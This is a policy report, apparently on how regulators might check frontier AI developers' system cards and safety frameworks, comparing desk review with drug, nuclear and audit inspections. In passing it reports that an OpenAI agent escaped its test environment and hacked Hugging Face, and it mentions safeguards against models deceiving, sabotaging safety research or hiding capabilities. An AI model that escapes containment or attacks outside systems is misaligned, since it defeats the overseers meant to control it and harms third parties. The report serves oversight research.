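| Result | The published figures, which Anthropic must now stand by | The ratings and scores are accurate and complete | The transcripts; low-scoring runs, which Anthropic left off one chart |
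| Conclusion | Anthropic made a decision and admitted uncertainty | The listed weaknesses rule out replacing an expert | How much improvement would change the decision |

Leaving the low-scoring runs off the chart makes the model look stronger, so it does not hide danger, and Anthropic discloses the omission beneath the chart. A reviewer should still ask for those runs, because a very low score can mean that a tool broke.

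### Comparing documents over time

In its June card for the previous model, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross CB-2. By September it had reached the same conclusion about a model with modest capability gains over Mythos 5. This position is coherent if helping a team a great deal is different from replacing its missing expert, and the reviewer's task is to find out where Anthropic draws that line.

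A developer may also have changed a threshold between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous risk report. A reviewer therefore has to compare the old and new definitions and establish which one applied to each model, because a more capable model can stay below a threshold if the developer relaxes it.

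Developers' explanations are a poor guide to changes in their safety frameworks. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual promises from one version to the next. In the eight revisions that came with a changelog or an announcement, the developer's account failed to identify 64 per cent of the 392 material changes. It did not mention about half of these unidentified changes at all, and for the rest it named only a general class of change. Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the changes to existing promises weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers left 70 per cent of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

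Google DeepMind, for example, had defined its threshold for AI research partly as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version removed the figure and the dates and referred only to historical rates, while the company described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement. A reviewer who had only the new version would not know that an earlier one included a number to check.

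Zhu's percentages are less certain than they look. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. The coders often disagreed about whether an announcement was clear or vague, but the finding that most changes were weakenings held when the coder changed. Zhu also found no fall in unidentified changes after SB 53's duty to justify revisions took effect in January 2026, but this is weak evidence because it compares only three revisions before that date with five after.

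Reviewers should save a dated copy of every document on the day it appears. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file without giving it a new version label, and two of those replacements changed the content materially. System cards change too. OpenAI (2026) noted on 22 September that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations in its GPT-6 Astra card and added results for the new versions. Because OpenAI dated the change, a reviewer can ask why it happened.

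Comparison also has to be quick. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), ten weeks after the 5.1 card. A three-month review of the earlier card would have ended after the model had been replaced.

### Comparing documents with outside evidence

Independent tests can expose a weak method that looks reasonable in a developer's report. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how OpenAI tested its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory problems from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both in a harder format that requires the model to find every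 correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. Scores in the easier format had probably reached their ceiling, so they didn't show o3's improvement.

OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. It had also stated which format it used, so a reader who knew the test could suspect a problem. Reed and colleagues found another gap of this kind in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When they added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of those comparisons is rough because the experts took the harder format of the virology test.

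A regulator can run its own tests through an ordinary customer account, but safeguards limit what the tests can show. Fable 5.1, the public version of Anthropic's model, blocks much of the biology that a CB-2 test would involve. A low score might therefore show that the filters work, but it would reveal little about the underlying model. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users, so a regulator would need Anthropic's agreement, or a power like the one in Article 92, to test it. Testing the public version is more useful for checking the safeguards, for instance whether Fable 5.1 refuses the requests Anthropic says it blocks.

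Real events are a third kind of outside evidence. After OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face in July, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the internally deployed model appeared to meet OpenAI's published definition of "Critical" cyber ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before development of such a model continues. By September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and described it as its first Critical model, which implies that it had not classed the models involved in July as Critical. Calvin may be wrong, since a single break-in does not show that a model can find flaws in many well-defended systems. But a regulator could ask whether any of the unreleased models involved was an early version of Astra, and when OpenAI first classed Astra as Critical.

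### Turning gaps into written questions

Each omission or conflict becomes a question that the developer has to answer with a record or a figure. "Please explain your elicitation" invites an essay. For the CB-2 claim, the reviewer might send these instead:

1. Which snapshot did each red teamer use, on what dates, and what did that snapshot and the final one score on the same biology tasks?
2. What were the scores of every RNA-design run on any snapshot, at any time or token limit, including runs missing from the card?
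3. What was the exact wording of the CB-2 threshold before and after the latest update, who approved the change, and when?
4. Before testing began, did anyone write down a result that would have led Anthropic to conclude that the model had crossed CB-2? If so, please supply the dated document.
5. How did Anthropic choose the red teamers, how long did each work with the model, and did any of them disagree with the conclusion?

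One answer to the third question could settle the issue of the moving threshold. Even a no to the fourth would be useful, because it would show that Anthropic decided what counted as crossing the threshold only after seeing the results. A European reviewer could put all five questions in a formal request for information. In California, the agency that receives the filings could only ask for voluntary answers.

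### Reporting checklists

A checklist helps reviewers notice what is absent, which is harder than criticising what is present. STREAM, the standard from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reports of chemical and biological tests, although no more than 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. Besides details of method such as the model version, elicitation and number of runs, they cover:

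- the danger the test is relevant to, the result that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question;
- the number and type of questions and how people or software marked them;
- the results under other test conditions;
- the comparison with human performance, including who the humans were;
- what the developer expects of models in the near future, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

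The reviewer marks each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a clear account of a poor test can score well. It also covers only tests with set tasks and scores. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it would apply to the RNA and virus-shell tests but not to the red teaming. Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on the red teaming.

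*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a template, the audit card, that focuses more on the people who carry out an evaluation. Evaluators use it to report who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They also justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and give an expiry condition, meaning a change, such as further training of the model, after which readers should no longer rely on the findings. A reviewer who applied the template to the Mythos 5.1 card would come straight to the fifth question above.

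### How complete the documents are

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, the three authors settled disagreements together, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single test came close to that. The best-reported test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

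None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No developer gave a sample question, full details of its elicitation, or a specific result that would prove its conclusion wrong. The last two omissions matter most to a reviewer. These reports were among the most detailed of the time, and Reed and colleagues left out companies that published too little to assess, so the average developer probably did worse.

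In April 2025, Staufer and colleagues published a review of 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and by outside testers. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine aspects, and the average was 0.86. The reports explained fairly well what the evaluators had tested and how. Only seven specified the evaluators' access, computing resources or time, and none stated when its findings would expire. Three gave details of how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, but these tended to concern the people hired to provide human comparison scores, not the evaluators.

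These gaps may exist partly because few documents called for the missing information. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, eight called for reports to cover matters such as selection and payment, and two for the evaluators' access and resources. The study's scores are coarse, and SB 53 and the Code of Practice have since added reporting duties, so a reviewer should check newer reports against the template rather than assume they have the same gaps.

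Transparency about training is weaker still. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models updated in December 2025, gives developers a point for each fact they disclose from a long list. The center's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company one point on the first 29 indicators, which cover training data and computing use. OpenAI earned it for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. Although these indicators do not cover dangerous capabilities, they affect whether the rules apply at all. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and OpenAI did not disclose how many it used.

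California's earlier AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, shows how little a developer may publish when a law defines the required content loosely. It requires developers to describe their training data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI responded with a short, high-level description and Google with a brief statement covering services from advertising to YouTube to Gemini. A reviewer who checked only whether the documents existed would pass both. SB 53 is more specific about what a transparency report must contain, but it does not require the number of runs, elicitation methods or sample questions that STREAM calls for.

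### The accusation against OpenAI under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group based its argument on a comparison of published documents, so the case is a fair test of document review.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires special safeguards for models with "High" cyber ability. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put the special safeguards in place before release. SB 53 requires large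 developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking such a commitment would violate the law.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied. The company reads the framework as requiring these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

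Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Calvin said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the new model lacked autonomy, because the company's previous, less advanced model already led global tests of autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. OpenAI had acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

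The documents prove less than either side suggests. They show that OpenAI made a promise about High models, treated this model as High, and published its narrower reading of the promise only when it released the model. The critics have the better case on the timing, since a developer that is allowed to interpret its framework at release can escape almost any promise in it. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on the framework's exact wording, and perhaps on whether a court would treat the narrower reading as a material change that needed its own justification. The documents can't show whether the model lacked autonomy or how strong the indirect tests were.

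A regulator could learn more from three records: the scores on the indirect autonomy tests, the Safety Advisory Group's minutes, and any pre-release messages in which staff discussed the "in conjunction with" condition. An early message would support OpenAI's account that it had always intended the condition. If the condition first appeared after staff realised that the safeguards weren't ready, the company would be in a much worse position. California's Attorney General would need subpoena powers to obtain these records. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

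### What a desk review misses

Readers cannot detect selective reporting from a well-written document. Suppose the model's true average score on the hypothetical biology test is 58 per cent, three points above the 55 per cent mark, and each rewording of the instructions shifts the measured score at random by about five points (one standard deviation). A team that tries one wording has a 27 per cent chance of a score below the mark. If it tries six and publishes the lowest score, the chance is about 85 per cent. In both cases the published table contains one score and an accurate description of how the team obtained it, so a reader who doesn't know about the other five scores cannot tell the two cases apart.

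Descriptions of elicitation are just as hard to check. A developer can truthfully write that its staff "refined the prompts until performance stopped improving" whether four engineers spent three weeks on the task or one spent an afternoon. A token limit is more concrete, which makes the RNA test the easiest part of Anthropic's claim to examine. But the reader still has to trust that the attempts used their full allowance and did not stop early because of a broken tool. Only the run logs can confirm that, and regrading the transcripts belongs to a later stage.

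The third blind spot is a test that did not happen as described. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack, in which an agent got out of its test environment through a software flaw. They said the company had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was secure and isolated. A description like this can be wrong without anyone lying, because the staff who write it may sincerely believe that the environment is sealed. A reviewer who reads their description will believe it too.

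The required filings would not have revealed the escape either. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. A reviewer who checked every SB 53 duty could have found OpenAI fully compliant.

Desk review also makes it easiest to criticise the developers that disclose the most. The conflict over snapshots in the Mythos 5.1 card is visible only because Anthropic explained that its red teamers had used an earlier version. Without that explanation, the card would have been consistent but less accurate. A regulator that asks only about contradictions gives developers a reason to write less, so it should question an unexplained omission at least as firmly as a conflict between two honest statements.

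## How drug, nuclear and financial regulators combine documents and visits

A regulator that reviews only documents relies on the developer's own account of its tests. Regulators of medicines, nuclear plants and company accounts also rely on documents written by the companies they oversee, but they send people to visit as well, at very different intervals and to check very different things. All of them have at some point accepted documents that were false or left out important information, and those cases are a good guide to what a visit has to include.

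### Drugs: from the application to the laboratory's original data

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States sends an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application includes clinical trial results, a description of how the company will make the drug, and tables of laboratory results. Some of these tables come from stability tests, in which the company stores samples at a fixed temperature and humidity, tests them after, say, three, six and nine months, and uses the results to justify the expiry date. FDA reviewers can check whether the tables are complete and support the expiry date, but they can't tell from the tables whether anyone tested the samples on the days listed.

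FDA inspectors check drug applications against the records at the plant. FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), in force since 10 August, requires every visit before approval to establish whether the plant's operations match the application and to include a data integrity audit. RAPS (2020), the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, quotes an earlier edition's description of this audit: "Audit and verify raw data at the facility that are associated with the product." The inspector traces a figure in the application back to the instrument's own file and the analyst's notes. If the data prove unreliable, the inspectors can extend the visit to medicines already on sale. The FDA can also invoke its Application Integrity Policy, under which it stops reviewing a company's applications until the company has shown that its data are valid.

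Document review and inspection are parts of one process. Before a visit, the reviewers give the inspectors a written list of their concerns, and the lead inspector reads the manufacturing part of the application and the findings of earlier inspections. The reviewers also help decide whether a visit is necessary, normally within 60 days of receiving the application. They consider the plant's inspection history, the complexity of the process, recalls and complaints, and any doubts about the accuracy of the data.

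After approval, the FDA inspects plants on a schedule based on risk. Congress abolished the fixed two-year interval for American plants in 2012. Across everything it regulates, including food and medical devices, the agency makes about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year (Sweeney, 2025, *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*). It reported a total of more than 17,000 for the 2025 fiscal year (FDA, 2026).

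In annual reports filed in 2006 and 2007, the Indian drug company Ranbaxy gave the FDA false dates for stability tests on several antibiotics. A reviewer would have seen an ordinary series of dates and results, but Ranbaxy had run some of the tests weeks or months after the reported dates. It had run others, which should have been months apart, on the same day or within a few days of each other. It also did not disclose that samples had been kept in a refrigerator for unknown periods, which slows the decay that a stability test measures.

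In 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to felony charges over drugs from two of its Indian plants, admitted the false dates and agreed to pay $500 million. Inspectors found serious problems at its plants from 2006 onwards, after a former manager, Dinesh Thakur, contacted the FDA in 2005. The visits might have found much less if nobody had told the agency where to look. In 2026 the FDA was still warning drugmakers about violations that included falsified laboratory test data, according to RAPS's *FDA cites Amazon and others for selling unapproved drugs*.

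### The rules that make laboratory records checkable

An inspector can trace a figure to its source only if the source still exists. American manufacturing rules therefore require drug laboratories to keep complete data from the tests that show a drug meets its standards, and to have a second person review the records. In guidance from December 2018, the FDA explains that a record must show who made it, and that the laboratory must make it at the time of the work and keep the original or a true copy. Computer systems should keep an audit trail, a time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted each entry.

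The same guidance forbids "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it gives the desired result. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch six times, gets five failures and one pass, and reports only the pass. The reported result would be accurate, but the laboratory would have broken the rules, and the audit trail would show all six tests. The hypothetical AI team that tried six wordings of its biology test and published the lowest score did the same thing. An inspector at an AI developer may find a log of such attempts, but can't point to a rule against them unless the developer's own framework contains one.

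### Records requests and remote assessments

The FDA can also demand a plant's records before an inspection or instead of one. Congress gave it this power over drug plants in 2012 and extended it to medical device makers and research sites in 2022, according to FDA's *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025). Refusing such a request is an offence. The FDA has sent warning letters to two Chinese makers of active pharmaceutical ingredients (APIs) that refused, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*.

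These requests became much more important in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most visits. RAPS reported that for foreign plants the agency relied on inspections by other countries' regulators, manufacturers' records and product samples. In April 2021, FDA's *Remote Interactive Evaluations of Drug Manufacturing and Bioresearch Monitoring Facilities* (2021) set out a further method, the remote interactive evaluation, in which officials watch a plant at work by live video, question staff by teleconference and look at data on a shared screen.

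The FDA has kept both methods, and its current general guidance, from June 2025, groups them as "remote regulatory assessments". *FDA Issues Final Guidance Addressing Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, stresses the FDA's position that such an assessment is not an inspection, though it can precede, prompt or follow one. Companies may decline a video evaluation without facing enforcement for that reason alone.

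A second guidance document, from September 2025, covers plants named in pending applications. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Final Guidance on Alternatives to Inspections* (2025) explains that the FDA may consider remote tools if it or a trusted foreign regulator has already inspected the plant for similar work, if the tools can adequately assess the particular risk, if patients urgently need the drug, or if officials can't travel. The guidance gives 15 business days as an example of a reasonable deadline for records, or 30 if the plant has to translate them. A company cannot ask for a remote assessment in place of a visit.

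The FDA also limits what remote tools can replace. The September guidance doesn't apply to routine surveillance of plants, inspections prompted by a specific problem, or inspections of research sites. In the draft guidance *Remote Interactive Evaluations of Drug Manufacturing and Bioresearch Monitoring Facilities* (2023), the agency planned to use video evaluations for applications only where no data integrity concerns required an inspection. It therefore relies less on remote review when it doubts a company's records. If a remote assessment leads to enforcement, the agency generally visits afterwards to confirm that the company has corrected the problem, according to the FDA's draft *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2024).

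The FDA calls the substitutes for on-site inspection a success in *Alternative Tools* (2025), the notice announcing its September guidance. Mary Denigan-Macauley of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified that record reviews and border sampling could not replace on-site inspections and that the FDA had built up a backlog, according to *Frequency and Quality of Foreign FDA Inspections*. Both can be right, because the FDA was describing decisions on pending applications, where it could choose remote tools plant by plant and often had an earlier inspection to build on. Denigan-Macauley was describing the oversight of foreign factories in general. Her account is closer to the situation of an AI regulator, which has no earlier inspections to build on.

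Visits have weaknesses too. Denigan-Macauley noted that the FDA gave foreign plants advance notice, which let them correct problems before inspectors arrived, and that inspectors relied on interpreters supplied by the plant. Sweeney explains that the FDA announces some visits so that the right records and people are there, and that foreign visits also involve visas and travel. A pilot in India in 2014–15 had already exposed problems that visits with long notice missed, according to *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency*. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced foreign inspections, and their number in India and China rose in the 2026 fiscal year, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

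The agency can also buy a product and test it without the company's cooperation. *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026) reports that the agency plans to test more prescription drugs for impurities and other faults, after an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that it had done so too rarely for years. A tablet bought from a pharmacy is the same as the ones patients swallow, but an AI regulator would learn less from an anonymous purchase because the filters on public models can hide how the underlying model behaves.

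### Nuclear plants: indicators and resident inspectors

Each quarter, the operators of all US nuclear power plants report about 17 performance indicators to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). These include unplanned shutdowns, leaks of reactor coolant and the readiness of emergency equipment. The NRC gives each indicator a colour. The shutdown indicator stays green for up to three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation, then turns white, yellow and red as the number rises.

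Indicators cover only problems that someone has noticed and counted, so the NRC also carries out baseline inspections at every plant, however good its figures are. Specialist teams inspect particular subjects such as fire protection. Resident inspectors, usually two or more to a site, work at the plant full time. They read the control-room logs, follow up the faults that staff record, watch tests and maintenance, and may go almost anywhere without asking first. The NRC limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to its staff. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to revise this oversight system to reduce unnecessary burdens, so inspection hours may fall.

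Even this system missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In early 2001 the operator of another plant had found dangerous cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. In August the NRC asked the operators of all reactors of that type what inspections they had made and what they had found. It wanted the nozzles at the most vulnerable plants checked by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until a refuelling shutdown in spring 2002. It assured the NRC in writing that its earlier inspections had found no leaks from the nozzles. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

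In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only the stainless-steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

FirstEnergy's written answers had been false. Boric acid deposits had kept staff from seeing parts of the reactor lid during the earlier inspections, and a photograph from the shutdown in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits running down from it. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and paid $28 million. Juries convicted two of its former engineers. NRC rules already required operators to give complete and accurate information, as Article 91 of the EU's AI Act does for model developers, but the threat of punishment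 did not prevent the false answers.

The indicators gave no warning either. Coolant leakage had risen but remained well below the permitted limit, and the NRC regarded the plant as a good performer. Resident inspectors were on site throughout and also missed the problem, which weakens the case for visits. They could have noticed that rust was clogging air filters, which staff had to change every other day instead of monthly, but nobody at the NRC connected this with the lid. Examining the bare metal, which is accessible only during a shutdown, or the original records and photographs of the last inspection would have settled the matter. The NRC asked only for a description of those inspections, which it received. In December 2002 its Inspector General concluded that the decision to let the reactor run had been influenced by a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

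### Nuclear safeguards: declared and undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the standard agreement, a state files an inventory of its nuclear material and the design of the facilities that hold it. Inspectors count and measure the material, check seals and review footage from surveillance cameras. How often they inspect depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. Inspections are roughly monthly for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, every three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and yearly for low-enriched uranium.

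Iraq had accepted such an agreement. Before 1991, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check the declared reactor fuel. They found it all present, most recently in November 1990. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and within months they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors had not visited because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material there.

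The earlier inspections had not been careless. They had shown that Iraq's declaration was correct, and no one had the practical means to show that it was complete. The IAEA now treats correctness and completeness as separate questions. Its Additional Protocol of 1997, a further agreement that states can sign, was mainly a response to the second. It changed three things:

- States must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on making nuclear fuel that uses no nuclear material, factories that produce parts for enrichment machines, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site.
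- Inspectors can go to places beyond those that hold declared material, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.
- They can take swabs, since enrichment leaves tiny particles of uranium on surfaces that are very hard to clean away.

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, a state may cover commercially sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still answer their question. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. It binds only states that accept it. Iran applied it provisionally but stopped in 2021.

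A frontier developer's filings raise the same two questions of correctness and completeness. The hypothetical biology team's table of three scores was correct, but it was incomplete if the team had also run a fourth set-up that scored 60 per cent. California's quarterly summaries cover models that a developer uses only internally, but an official who reads one has no way to find a model the developer has left out. More visits to the same records would not help, just as weekly visits to Iraq's reactor fuel would not have helped. Inspectors would need a list of runs that the developer did not compile for them, or the right to search the system that produced the list.

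### Company accounts: the audit opinion and the working papers

Companies with shares traded in the United States file annual accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff must review each company's filings at least once every three years. The staff compare the accounts with the rules and with earlier filings, send written questions, and later publish the letters and replies. In this desk review, they don't normally see invoices or bank statements. The main assurance that the figures are accurate is the opinion of an outside auditor, which the company also files.

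The wording of that opinion is largely standard. The auditor states that the accounts are presented fairly "in all material respects" and that the audit followed the required standards. Auditors of larger companies also describe the hardest judgements they faced. But an auditor who checked hundreds of transactions and one who checked none can sign nearly identical pages, because the opinion gives the conclusion while the evidence stays in the auditor's files. A developer's statement that a model "does not cross" a threshold also gives a conclusion without the evidence, though system cards contain far more detail than audit opinions do.

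After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to examine those files. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. The inspectors choose audits mostly by risk and partly at random, then read the working papers and question the audit team. They can do this because auditing standards require papers that let an experienced auditor who had no part in the work understand what the team did, what evidence it found and why it reached its conclusion. The firm must complete the file soon after signing the opinion, delete nothing afterwards, and keep the file for seven years.

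The PCAOB found that 39 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2024 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down from 46 per cent in 2023. For the American firms of the four largest networks, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. The rates across all audits are probably lower, because inspectors look for risky audits and the most difficult parts of them. An auditor can also sign a correct opinion without having done the work to justify it, just as a careless AI team can correctly place a model below a threshold. Investors had nonetheless read the unsupported opinions as equivalent to the rest.

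In an extreme case, the SEC in May 2024 accused BF Borgers, a small Colorado audit firm, of a fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. According to the SEC, staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as the current year's work, and the papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. Anyone who read only the audit opinions would have missed the fraud, and an inspector who read a single year's file might have missed it too, because the file was full and looked normal. Comparing two years' files would reveal the copying, as would asking the supposed participants about a meeting.

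Inspected firms also have a reason to find out what inspectors will choose. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting networks, paid $50 million after senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB had independently chosen to inspect. The staff used the lists to improve the working papers before the inspections.

### What carries over to AI developers

The record-keeping rules are the easiest to apply to AI developers. Software already logs every test run, so a developer would have little extra to write, but it would have to keep the logs of all runs, including abandoned ones, prevent staff from altering them unnoticed, and close the file by a fixed date after the model's release. California's SB 53 requires much less, since its five-year retention rule doesn't cover transcripts. A regulator could introduce these rules before hiring any inspectors, and without them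 later inspectors might find little to inspect.

The FDA's method of combining document review with inspection also transfers to AI developers. Questions raised by a desk review, such as which model snapshot each of Anthropic's red teamers used, could serve as the inspection plan. Reviewers could first settle the simpler ones by written request.

Settled standards are harder to carry over to AI. A drug inspector can cite a numbered rule that a laboratory has broken, and a PCAOB inspector can cite an auditing standard. AI has no agreed standard for how much elicitation is enough, or for what score shows that a model could help someone make a weapon. An inspector could establish quite firmly that a developer's published account differs from its records, but a finding that the testing was inadequate would rest on the inspector's own judgement, and the developer could dispute it with equally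 qualified experts.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills sees this uncertainty as a reason for closer oversight. He proposes supervision like that of banks, in which officials have standing access to documents, meetings and staff, and discretion over how to respond. They could start with informal guidance and learn what good practice looks like before anyone writes detailed rules. He concedes that officials may use this discretion arbitrarily, or defer to an industry that pays much better than government. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, limits supervision to fields where no other form of regulation can do the job. Frontier AI may be one, but Davis-Besse shows the risk of this discretion, because the NRC's staff had full access and used their judgement to let the reactor run.

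AI models also change much faster than the products these regulators inspect. A drug plant may make the same tablet for years, so an inspection remains informative long afterward. The FDA allows itself 60 days to decide whether it needs to visit. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only 69 days after the 5.1 card, so on the FDA's timetable officials would have had nine days to inspect 5.1 before its successor came out. Audit inspection is a better pattern to follow. The PCAOB examines finished work and expects the firm to correct its methods for the next audit. An AI inspector could do the same, because a developer tends to reuse its test software, staff and review procedures from one model to the next.

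The third gap is that AI tests leave little physical evidence. Inspectors can find corroded steel, as at FirstEnergy's reactor, or uranium particles even when a company's records are false. The evidence about an AI test is almost entirely digital, and the developer controls the machines that hold it. Someone with sufficient access could delete a run and its entry in the database. However, a developer that has kept the exact model version and the test code can repeat a test in front of inspectors, whereas a laboratory can't retest a sample it has used up. Inspectors could also adapt a check used by financial auditors, who write directly to a company's bank to confirm its balance. Where a developer rents its computers, the cloud company's usage records could reveal large runs missing from the developer's list. These records would be less useful for a small biology test, which uses too little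 computing to stand out.

Requiring licences or approvals may matter more than how regulators combine documents and visits. A drugmaker can refuse a video evaluation, but few would want to, because refusing may delay the drug's approval. Nuclear operators need a licence to run a reactor, and auditors must register with the PCAOB to audit public companies. No frontier developer needs permission to release a model in California, New York or the EU. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but it has to build a case first, while the FDA can withhold approval until the company produces the evidence.

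Wills proposes closing this gap with a law that bars companies from activities such as training models above a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. The law would give AI inspectors the leverage that inspectors in other industries have, though the NRC had that leverage at Davis-Besse and did not use it.

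## Measured differences between document checks and visits

Ranbaxy and Davis-Besse are famous because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often a visit turns up what the documents missed. Economists have measured this for importers, factories, banks and taxpayers. Their results are easy to misread because a visit can have three separate effects. Inspectors may detect breaches that a document reviewer would miss. The company may behave better afterwards, which is deterrence. It may also have to correct its filings, which makes the next desk review more accurate. One effect can occur without the others; for example, inspectors who find nothing may still scare a company into complying.

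### How many breaches each method finds

The cleanest comparison comes from Norway, where in 2007 the environmental agency began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics, which it had hardly policed before. The agency had a list of about 2,000 importers but little idea which ones broke the rules, and it could make only about 50 visits a year. It therefore chose firms at random, some for a visit and some for a "self-audit". Both methods used the same form, about eight pages long. In a self-audit the firm filled it in and posted it back, and on a visit an official filled it in at the firm. Agency staff then read every form and recorded whether it showed a violation.

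Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed 534 environmental audits of firms that were randomly assigned to an on-site visit (114) or a self-audit by post (420). Officials found at least one violation in 54 per cent of the on-site audits and 30 per cent of the self-audits. Random assignment means the two groups should have broken the rules about equally often, so the self-audits missed nearly half of the violators that visits would have exposed. The measured gap is 24 percentage points, but with a sample this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 34. Telle mistakenly writes that self-audits detected violations in "80 percent fewer" firms. The detection rate was 44 per cent lower for self-audits than for visits, or equivalently 80 per cent higher for visits than for self-audits.

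The agency did not record how serious the violations were, so the additional ones found through visits may have been mostly minor. Some firms may also have answered honestly but misunderstood the rules. The main limitation in applying this evidence to AI is that a self-audit is weaker than a good desk review. The Norwegian officials judged each firm on its own answers to a fixed form, whereas a reviewer of a system card has much more information to compare. The closest AI equivalent is the European Commission's November request that OpenAI and Anthropic count their own incidents.

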